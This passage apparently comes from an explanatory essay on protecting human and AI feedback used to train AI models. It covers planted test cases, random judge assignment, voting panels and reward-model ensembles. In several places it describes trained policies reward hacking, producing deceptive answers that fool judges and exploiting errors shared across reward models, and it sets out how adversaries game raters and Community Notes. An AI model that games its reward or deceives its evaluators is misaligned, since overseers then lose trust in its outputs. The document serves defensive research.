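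The experiment can't show how much of this was due to random assignment, because every plant in the new system received the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests they had their own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, an auditor would still gain business by being lenient. Without repeat measurements, a plant could pay its assigned auditor to lie, and without an adequate fee, the auditor might not take the measurements at all.

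The plants knew which auditor they had and when the visits would take place, so the experiment didn't test secrecy either. A developer can add secrecy, because the pesticide's maker never needs to know who judges the summaries. Gujarat later extended random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL, software has made the assignments since 2015, so neither auditors nor regulators can choose who audits a plant. Annotation projects could also use software to assign judges at random, so that an adversary gains nothing by bribing the manager who would otherwise hand out the work.

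### Limiting what an adversary learns by trial

An adversary who can't choose the judge may be able to keep trying until a susceptible one comes along. If each attempt goes to a new judge at random, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When f is 10%, an adversary has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. A scammer who needs only one approved ad could therefore benefit from random assignment. The platform can limit the number of attempts or return a resubmitted ad to the judge who rejected it. An adversary who needs a majority of the labels on a subject gains much less from a single success.

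Adversaries also learn from each attempt. Bursztein recommends giving them as little feedback as possible, as late as possible, and avoiding detailed error codes and confidence values. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 50, and a spammer lowers a message's score from 90 to 80 by removing a phrase. A spammer who can see the scores knows that the change helped, but one who sees only that the filter blocked both versions learns almost nothing from comparing them.

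A spammer with hundreds of accounts can get around a per-account limit, but a delay in results is harder to avoid when each attempt builds on the result of the last. If every result takes a day, 20 successive improvements take 20 days, however many accounts the spammer has.

These measures can also make honest verdicts harder to collect. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting Gmail's spam folder by how suspicious each message was, which would have helped users find legitimate mail the filter had caught. But the order would also have shown spammers who test their messages how close they were to the inbox. Keeping the order secret meant giving up a way to get more "Not Spam" clicks, already scarce, from honest users. Delays and vague explanations also make it harder to appeal the removal of a legitimate post.

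A developer can't hide the reward from the policy in the same way, because the policy is trained on it. The policy gets as many trials as the training budget allows, and each one receives a score.

### What rotation costs

New judges need training. If it takes four hours to teach someone enough about pesticides to judge the summaries, training costs $140 per judge at the $35 an hour used earlier. The 50 verdicts cost another $87.50, so the total is $227.50 with one judge and $1,487.50 with ten. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. A developer could similarly keep a group of specialists on one subject and assign comparisons at random within the group, but a small group is easier for an adversary to identify.

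Rotating judges may also make labels less consistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent annotators, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They weren't testing rotation, but the result shows how much ratings can depend on who is judging. If the whole team changes at once, a sudden shift in the verdicts on the pesticide could come from the new judges or from an attack. Replacing a few people at a time would make it easier to tell which, because the developer could check whether the judges who stayed had changed their verdicts too.

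A larger team gives an adversary more people to approach. If 1% of judges would accept a bribe, a team of 10 has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a team of 200 has an 87% chance. But each judge on the larger team sees fewer of the comparisons that matter. With random assignment and one verdict per comparison, an adversary who wanted 26 of the 50 pesticide labels would need to control about 104 of the 200 judges. One seller asked $70 for an annotation account, and at that price 104 accounts would cost about $7,300. If judges could choose their own comparisons, a single account might be enough.

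## Testing judges with planted cases

Random assignment works better when fewer judges share a weakness, so a developer needs to know how many judges a given deception would fool. One way to find out is an adversarial audit, in which a team builds convincing items that it knows are wrong, called planted cases, hides them among the judges' ordinary work and counts how many the judges approve. The share approved estimates the false approval rate.

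For the pesticide, the team could take a study that found harm to bees and write two summaries, one that reports the finding and a more polished one that leaves it out. Judges would receive the pair among their usual comparisons. The team already knows which summary is accurate, so it would keep the judges' verdicts on this pair out of the training data.

Annotation projects often include questions with known answers, but easy ones mainly catch people who click without reading. If one of two summaries describes the wrong study, for example, anyone who reads both will notice. A judge who would fall for a well-written falsehood would still pass, and so would a judge hired by the pesticide's maker. To catch these judges, a planted case has to be about as convincing as the adversary's own work. Repeating some of the judges' real work, as the engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, requires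 no invented cases, but it can only reveal deceptions that are already happening.

### How many cases an audit needs

The formula for an adversary's chance of success in n attempts also gives the audit team's chance of seeing a failure. If f is the false approval rate, at least one of n planted cases fools a judge with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

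The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when f is small, ln(1 − f) is about −f. A false approval rate of 10% therefore takes about 30 planted cases to detect, and a rate of 1% takes about 300. If the judges catch all 300 planted cases, the team can be 95% confident that the false approval rate for cases of that kind is below about 1%.

Measuring how often judges approve planted cases takes more cases than showing that they sometimes do. If judges approve 30 of 100 planted cases, the estimated rate is 30%, plus or minus 9 points. The cases also need to differ from one another, because 300 verdicts on the same misleading summary provide little evidence about how judges would handle any other summary.

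At the $1.75 per verdict used earlier, 300 verdicts spread across the whole team cost $525, plus the much greater expense of building the cases. Giving 300 cases to each of 200 judges would cost $105,000 in verdicts alone. Finding a judge who fails often takes fewer cases. If someone hired to favour the pesticide picks the incomplete summary 80% of the time, they have a 96% chance of failing at least one of two planted comparisons about it. But if the same comparisons fool honest judges 20% of the time, 36% of honest judges will also fail at least one. A failure by itself is therefore poor grounds for dismissing a judge, but it is a reason to check their other work on the subject.

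### Correcting the labels

Once a developer has estimated the false approval rate, it can work out how much the judges' approval is worth. In the formula for approval given earlier, c is the share of outputs that are right and t is the share of right outputs that judges approve. Solving for c gives:

c = (approval − f) / (t − f)

In the earlier example, approval rose from 60% to 72.5% although the policy gave no more right answers. If an audit found that t was still 80% but f had risen to 65%, the formula would give c = 0.075/0.15, or 50%, the same as before. The audit has to include right items as well as wrong ones because the formula uses both rates.

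The result is sensitive to errors in f. The formula would give a c of 63% if f were 60%, and 25% if f were 70%. Estimating f from 300 wrong planted cases would leave about that much uncertainty.

The two rates can also set the weight of each label. An approval multiplies the odds that an output is right by t/f. That ratio is 2 when judges approve 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, but falls to 1.23 if they approve 65% of wrong ones. Taking the ratio's logarithm gives a weight that can be added across independent labels. The rise from 40% to 65% leaves an approval with 30% of its original weight and a rejection with about half. If judges approve wrong outputs as often as right ones, their verdicts carry no information and the developer should discard them.

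With comparisons, planted cases provide information that no training method could extract from the labels alone. In the worked example, 80% of the labels on the pesticide favoured the incomplete summary. If the judges also fail 24 of 30 planted comparisons about the pesticide, their error rate is 80%. The formula for label errors then gives a true preference for the accurate summary of (0.20 − 0.80) / (1 − 1.60), or 100%.

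A developer could then reverse the labels, but this would be risky. The corrected preference would be 88% if the true error rate were 90%, and an impossible 125% if it were 70%. Reversal also assumes that the real comparisons deceive judges as often as the planted ones do. Discarding the 50 labels and having a toxicologist replace them would be safer.

### Fictional bombs and covert tests at airports

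Airports have long used planted cases to test the screeners who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener spots the threat, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Many countries require the system, and at many airports EU rules require screeners who miss too many images to be retrained and retested before they can return to work.

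Screeners detect most of the threats in these images but find many of the images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average detection rate of 88% at a European airport. They then asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic because the threat was at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

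If screeners caught every unrealistic image, all their misses were among the other 66%, and their miss rate on realistic images was about 18% instead of 12%. Riz à Porta and colleagues likewise conclude that the official rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the images also do better on a certification test.

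Covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a checkpoint, are closer to a real attack. In 2015, auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security got prohibited items through in 67 of 70 attempts. Zenko writes in *How Not to Red Team* that the head of their office told Congress the auditors had no specialist training. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), from the department's Office of Inspector General, describes another round of tests at 20 airports in 2017. The results are classified, but Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reports that when ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source said it was "in the ballpark".

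These failure rates can't be compared directly with the 12% of projected images that screeners missed in Europe, because the American tests covered whole checkpoints. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that the 2015 tests also examined the technology and the procedures. A weapon could therefore get past an attentive screener because the equipment didn't reveal it.

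The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had also been running about 6,500 covert tests of its own a year. Local staff organised them, and the screeners did fairly well. When outside contractors ran the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners there did worse than they had in the local tests. Officials at seven of ten airports told GAO they had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates were probably too high.

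Tests can also be too hard. In 2013, the head of the TSA told Congress that its most expert testers could hide items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could, according to ABC News. A failure rate from such tests would overstate the danger from an ordinary smuggler. The TSA uses screeners' results on projected images to adjust the difficulty. It may replace an image that nearly everyone catches, and it reassesses one that screeners often miss in case it is unrealistically hard.

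An audit has little value if nobody acts on it. GAO found that TSA headquarters neither required local managers to carry out the recommendations from covert tests nor tracked whether they had. Zenko quotes the inspector general as saying that, after 115 audits in eleven years, tests of certain systems showed "no resulting improvement".

### Why people miss rare threats

Airports plant threats partly because real ones are rare. In a 2005 experiment with artificial luggage images, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people were about four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of images contained one as when half did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which recounts this result, adds that some of these misses may happen because people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*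 reports the same effect in a luggage-screening game, where players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The closest real example of an adversarial audit comes from medicine. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six readers.

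One condition was a real clinic and the other a laboratory, so they differed in setting as well as in the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that the difference in setting is unlikely to explain the gap, because radiologists should be at least as motivated when they believe the patients are real.

If the same thing happens with text, a developer who tests judges in a special session full of deceptive summaries will overestimate how well they detect deception. This is an inference, because finding a tumour in an image is very different from noticing what a summary leaves out. But it suggests keeping planted cases rare, which makes an audit slow. At one planted case per 100 items, judges must review 30,000 items to see 300 planted cases.

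### When the test also trains the judges

Planted cases can improve the judges as well as test them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and, after each answer, showed them where it was.

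The benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that planted targets drew the students' attention to shapes of the same kind but did not make them examine more of each display.

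Judges might similarly learn to notice missing bees without getting better at noticing invented statistics. If the team kept planting summaries that omit the bees and telling judges when they had missed the omission, the measured false approval rate would fall while the rate for other deceptions stayed the same. Feedback also makes a case unreliable for later tests, since a judge who knows the answer may tell other judges. The team could give feedback on some cases and keep others secret for measurement.

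Practice with planted targets may also have drawbacks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them was no better than having a second person check each image. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones in an earlier experiment but also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. A content moderator who became too suspicious would remove more legitimate posts, so an audit should also track how often judges reject correct planted cases.

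### Auditing moderators and annotators

Planted cases could show a platform what share of violations its reviewers miss, which its own statistics can't do because they count only the violations it eventually finds. If a team submitted 300 scam ads and reviewers approved 60, the platform would know that about 20% of such ads get through. The planted ads would have to use cloaking where real scammers do, and the platform would have to stop the approved ones before they reached the public. Evans and colleagues took a similar precaution by blocking their planted mammograms from producing official results.

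Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest what an audit of AI annotation might find. The researchers knew the correct answers but the judges didn't, and the judges approved 65% of the wrong arguments from one trained policy. At that rate, three planted cases would have had a 96% chance of fooling at least one judge. A small audit can therefore find a serious problem, and a developer needs hundreds of cases only to rule out a rare one. The judges were recruits who worked for a few weeks at most, and professional annotators might do better or worse.

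### Unknown tricks, recognised tests and missing answers

An audit covers only the deceptions that somebody thought to plant. This limit is more worrying because Becker and colleagues found that practice with known tricks gave no protection against a target that was never planted. A developer can widen the audit by paying outsiders for each new trick that works and by adding every real deception it discovers.

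The policy can also supply planted cases. On questions with known answers, such as programming problems with a full set of tests, the developer can collect the policy's wrong answers that the reward model scores highest and send them to the judges. The developer doesn't have to invent deceptive answers, because training has already produced them. This helps against the policy but not against an outside adversary who uses a different method.

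Another objection is that dishonest judges will behave well when they recognise a test. If judges recognise a share r of planted cases and always answer those correctly, the measured false approval rate is (1 − r) times the real one. If they recognise half the cases, a real rate of 40% would be measured as 20%. The radiologists' experience shows that good planted cases can go unnoticed, but the airport images show that poor ones can be easy to recognise.

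Planted cases are harder to recognise when the team makes each one by changing one part of a real item and uses it only a few times. The person who assigns the work shouldn't know which items are planted, because they might warn the judges. Zenko suggests that airport testers may have tipped off screeners they knew. Even if a judge hired by the pesticide's maker suspected a test, they wouldn't know which items were planted. They would have to either judge every comparison about the pesticide honestly, which would make the bribe worthless, or risk exposure.

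Developers often most need human verdicts on questions with no known answer. They can sometimes still test judges on these questions by damaging something they know to be accurate. For example, they can remove the finding about bees from an accurate summary about a pesticide, and they don't need to know everything about the pesticide to know that the finding is missing. On questions of taste, they can measure how much a manipulation changes the verdict without deciding which verdict is right, much as Liu and colleagues measured the effect of their rewritten debate speeches. When experts can't yet agree on a scientific question, developers can only test judges on similar questions that experts have settled and hope that the results carry over.

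### Testing the reward model

Some researchers attack the reward model instead of the judges, then train it to resist those attacks. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a language model learned to write bad answers that a chosen reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. One reward model favoured answers that only repeated the prompt, and another favoured answers without punctuation.

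Four people then compared the bad answers with ordinary ones. They disagreed with the reward model that the answers had fooled on 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on which of three models it was. The weakness was therefore mostly in the models, and an audit of the people would have found little wrong. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer. With the new reward model, a policy could train for two to three times as many steps before it stopped improving on its starting point.

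This method would probably miss a deception that had already fooled the judges. It finds bad answers through disagreement between two reward models, but two models trained on the same deceived judges' ratings would both give the summary without the bees the higher score. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss bad answers that all their reward models score highly.

Adversarial training, like planted cases, has trouble with unfamiliar tricks. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training a model to resist swapped words often did little to protect it from irrelevant sentences inserted into an answer. Combining several kinds of training worked better, but no method gave complete protection against any attack.

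Showing the same planted case to the judges and the reward model helps to locate a fault.

| Judges | Reward model | Likely problem | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model learned the wrong pattern | Train it on more cases of this kind |
| Wrong | Wrong | The labels are probably wrong too | Replace the labels and give judges better evidence |
| Wrong | Right | The judges are weak here, but the model learned correctly from other labels | Keep the judges' new labels on this subject out of training |

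Developers can apply the same idea to the trained model. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, recommends testing new filters on a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content. Unlike held-out labels, its answers don't have to come from the judges, so the developer can check them independently. If false votes have taught a new filter to accept a known kind of spam, the filter should fail the test before it reaches any users.

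The developer should require a pass on each subject separately. In a set of 1,000 comparisons, a reward model that got all ten about the pesticide wrong would lose only one percentage point from its overall score.

The set also needs regular additions, because spammers change their methods and a developer who keeps adjusting a filter until it passes may end up with one that handles little beyond those examples. Planted cases that fooled the judges are good candidates for the next version, since those judges' labels are likely to contain the same mistake.

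## Combining several judges

If planted cases show that judges often approve wrong items, one response is to ask several judges about every item and record the majority's verdict. Voting is good at removing mistakes that judges make independently, but it does little about shared mistakes, which are the kind an adversary tries to cause.

### Majority voting and its hidden premise

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the appeal of panels to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows.

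Suppose a deception fools each of five judges 30% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are fooled:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%. Now suppose that a quarter of the items fool each judge 90% of the time, and the rest fool each judge 10% of the time. Each judge is still wrong on 30% of items (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), so testing each judge across all items would give the same result as before. The difficult quarter is a shared blind spot, meaning a kind of item that fools most judges for the same reason. On those items, the majority is almost always wrong.

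| Judges per item | Wrong majorities, independent errors | Wrong majorities, shared blind spot | Adversary's success using only the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| 5 | 16% | 25% | 99% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 99.9% |
| 21 | 3% | 25% | almost 100% |

When judges share a blind spot, adding more of them never brings the error rate below 25%. An adversary has no reason to send easy items, so the last column matters most, and extra judges raise the error rate in that column. In the worked example, the pesticide's maker fooled single judges on 40 of 50 comparisons. With the same 80% chance of fooling each judge, it would fool a majority of five judges on about 47 of the 50.

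Voting still helps when a deception works on fewer than half the judges. If it fools 20% of them, a majority vote among five judges reduces wrong verdicts from 20% to 6%. A developer should therefore use planted cases to measure the false approval rate on a subject before paying for more votes on it.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Statisticians summarise shared errors with an effective number of judges:

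n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. In the example with the blind spot, ρ is 0.57, so five judges are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or 1.75. The formula measures how much statistical information the votes contain but doesn't directly predict how often the majority will be right.

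Kohli tested nine AI models from seven families as judges. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

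All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Some of these items were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people was not always wrong. But the nine models did no better on a test with clearer answers, in which they chose between two chatbot responses. On that test they were equivalent to 2.0 judges, and the best single model scored 95.5%, compared with 92.7% for the panel.

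### Weighting judges by their record

If some judges are better than others, their votes could count for more. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each judge's reliability without knowing the right answers:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing their verdicts with these guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to judges who made fewer errors.
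4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

When there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally likely, a judge who is right with probability a gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% judge can outvote five 60% judges.

The method works well if careless judges make scattered mistakes. It fails when most judges miss the same thing, because it starts from the majority verdict. If four judges in five don't notice that the bees were left out, the method counts the fifth judge's correct verdicts as errors. On Kohli's sentence pairs it scored 70.7%, slightly below a simple majority vote. Across four datasets, neither this method nor weights based on the correct answers closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

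Weighting can also help a hired judge. A judge who answers 950 comparisons correctly and lies on the 50 about the pesticide is right 95% of the time and gets a weight of 2.94. Two honest judges who are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2.77, so the liar outvotes them on the pesticide.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests a way to assess chatbot users whom nobody has vetted. The developer shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should reduce the influence of careless users, but a user with an agenda could pass by lying about only one subject. The developer can guard against this by estimating each user's reliability separately for each subject, using planted cases with known answers.

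### When most judges are hostile

A developer can sometimes recover good verdicts even if most of the judges are working for an adversary. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proved this for a system in which n people rate n items and only a fraction α of the raters are reliable. The others can lie and collude, and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The developer wants to find the best items, which make up a fraction β of the total, and can personally check a few.

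The method depends on reliable raters roughly agreeing with one another, so that they form a large group with similar opinions. If 20% of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The developer checks a few randomly chosen items and keeps the group whose ratings best match the results.

Let k be the number of ratings from each person, k₀ the number of items the developer checks, and ε the loss of quality the developer will tolerate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee requires:

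k ≥ C₁ / (βα³ε⁴)

k₀ ≥ C₂ × ln(1 / (αβε)) / (βε²)

The theorem doesn't specify the constants C₁ and C₂. If both conditions hold, with at least 99% probability the method selects βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best βn. Neither k nor k₀ depends on n, so the developer doesn't have to check more items as the project grows.

The trusted checks are essential when fewer than half the raters are reliable, because the hostile raters could copy the reliable ones' behaviour exactly but apply it to the wrong items. The two groups would look the same, and only an outside check could show which was right.

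The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't give a practical budget. If half the raters are reliable, half the items are wanted and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 160,000 ratings per person and about 740 trusted checks, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings per person is probably higher than necessary.

The guarantee may also fail to protect a developer against a deception about one subject. It covers average quality, so if ε is 0.05, every selected item about a subject could be wrong if that subject makes up 5% of the selection. The proof assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, and honest raters who are fooled by the deception don't count as reliable on that subject.

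### Voting rules that remove the reward for lying

Judges may also lie to get more influence over the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that standard preference training can behave like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. This gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences.

Suppose five judges each compare every pair of three summaries. Summary A reports the harm to bees, B omits it, and C describes the wrong study. Three judges prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to A and A to C. If all five are honest, A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. But if the two who favour B pretend to prefer C to A, A wins only six and B comes first with seven. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank the summaries in the same order as their wins.

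Some rules are harder to manipulate. For example, a rule that picks the summary that beats each rival head to head would still choose A, which beats both B and C by three votes to two. However, no rule solves the problem completely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a voting rule never rewards lying, either one voter decides everything or only two options can ever win. Kleine Buening and colleagues used this theorem to prove their limit on fully strategyproof training.

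They also propose a compromise based on the median. The developer estimates each judge's preferences separately, as weights on features of the answers, and takes the middle value for each feature. Suppose four judges give "reports harm to wildlife" weights of 1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, and a fifth gives it −10. The average is −1, so one extreme judge reverses the group's preference. The median is 1.2, and it would still be 1.2 if the fifth judge's weight were −1,000.

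Because the estimates are imprecise, the method also trains the policy against the worst case within the margin of error. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the most a judge can gain by lying shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per judge. The proof assumes simple preferences and restricts which policies are available.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more optimistic about ordinary RLHF. They prove that it becomes strategyproof if judges always choose the answer they prefer. A judge who mildly prefers one side and chooses it in only 60% of their verdicts could gain influence by choosing it every time, but a judge who already does so can't exaggerate any further. The result applies to a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model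 predicts. It doesn't cover a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer, so the two judges who favoured summary B could still gain by lying.

Another approach is to reward honesty directly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) updates workers' weights over time in an attempt to give truthful workers more influence or pay. A bribe could still be worth more to a worker than the lost pay.

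All these methods protect against people who misrepresent what they want. A judge hired to favour summary B can vote for B every time without exaggerating. Under a strategyproof rule, that vote still counts as much as an honest one.

### Agreement between opposed camps

To find agreement between people who usually disagree, Community Notes predicts the rating that user u will give note n as:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

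A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall average is μ, and i_u measures how generous the user is. The user's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match. The note's helpfulness, after allowing for everything else, is i_n. X normally displays a note only if i_n is above about 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.17, no rater is unusually generous, and there are two camps with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. If both camps rate a note helpful, a slant of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.83 fit the ratings, so the note appears. Now suppose 900 people from one camp rate a note helpful and 100 from the other rate it unhelpful. A slant of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.33 fit these ratings exactly, so the note stays hidden despite 90% support. Another thousand helpful ratings from the first camp would not change these values.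 The real calculation also pulls the values towards zero, so actual scores are lower.

An adversary therefore gains little from many accounts in one camp, but could gain from a few that appear to belong to different camps. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimate from past data from X that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have passed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. They estimate a cost of about $30 for one note.

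The estimate covers only the formula, not X's other safeguards, such as its checks for accounts that rate alike. Several members of the research team work on Community Notes, and X added another safeguard as part of the study. It now recalculates a note's score from only the ratings it requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original score. Requesting ratings at random gives the same protection as assigning other judges at random. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, the attack would need about 100 times as many accounts.

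The formula makes it hard to promote a bad note but easier to block a good one, because a group only has to withhold its agreement. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated 20% of raters could suppress every helpful note with a particular slant while leaving other notes unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to their slant, as few as 5% could suppress nearly all of them. Even with no hostile raters, the system failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes in most of the realistic conditions they tried.

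A developer could use the same approach for chatbot answers, but would have to choose the right groups. The formula places viewpoints on a single scale, which usually reflects politics. Conservatives and progressives may both miss a finding that someone has left out of a summary. On the pesticide, agreement between farmers and beekeepers would be more informative.

### Ensembles of reward models

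A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores instead of combining judges. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained policies on the worst-case reward across an ensemble, which is the lowest score that any of the models gives an answer. A policy then gets a high reward only if every model scores its answer highly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapted this idea.

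Combining reward models helps when they learn different wrong patterns from the same data. Eisenstein et al. (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, especially when the models already differed before preference training. But policies still exploited some errors that all the models shared.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit when several AI evaluators scored a model's work as it learned to solve mathematics problems. The scores were smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. As training continued, accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

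Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why averaging has a limit. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The first part of the variance shrinks as the developer adds models, but the second approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, five models remove 40% of the variance and an unlimited number would remove only 50%. A policy that tries more answers is also more likely to find one that all the models overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the overstatement that grows with √(ln K), where K is the number of answers tried.

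Labels from deceived judges are an extreme case of shared error. Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the deceived judges' labels from the worked example. Each model learns to score the incomplete summary about 1.39 higher than the other. Averaging the models' scores leaves that gap unchanged, and taking the lowest score for each summary also leaves the incomplete one ahead. The developer sees no disagreement between the models that would warn of the error. Training each model on a different ten of the 50 comparisons wouldn't help either, because each model would have a chance well below 1% of receiving mostly accurate labels.

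Dividing the labels by judge could help if only a few judges were dishonest. Suppose two hired judges supplied 26 false labels, and each of five reward models learned from a different part of the team. The false labels would reach at most two of the models, and the median of the five scores would still favour the accurate summary if the other three models had enough honest labels on the pesticide. This is an inference from how medians work, and dividing the labels wouldn't help if the adversaries had fooled judges throughout the team.

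Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates a summary by one point, the scores look exactly as they would if the summary were one point better. The developer needs an outside measure of quality, but that measure can be wrong too, so Afrin and Shihab recommend using two whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge.

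### Panels of people and AI judges

AI judges can read a 40-page study in seconds, which makes them useful to pair with human judges who have only three minutes. But they have their own weaknesses. For example, Wu measured how readily some of them accept a false account of their own choice. A mixed panel is useful only if people and AI models are wrong about different things.

The strongest AI judges tend to be wrong about the same things. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, almost the same as in the blind-spot example. Together, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies didn't help, since their errors coincided about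 as often as those of three Gemini models from Google.

Errors by strong and weak models coincided much less, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but that didn't necessarily make it more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three models from different companies. On 300 comparisons about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

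An effective size calculated from all items can also hide an attack on part of the panel. Hossain and colleagues simulated such an attack by changing the reference answers on items where judges with a known bias had already supported the other answer. The panel's effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0 independent judges, even though its majority verdicts became less reliable. They recommend checking for shared errors with about 100 trusted examples. A developer should add more examples on subjects that an adversary might target.

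There is less evidence about people. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine AI models. But the study treated whatever answer most people chose as correct, including any mistake that most of them shared, so the comparison may overstate how independent people are.

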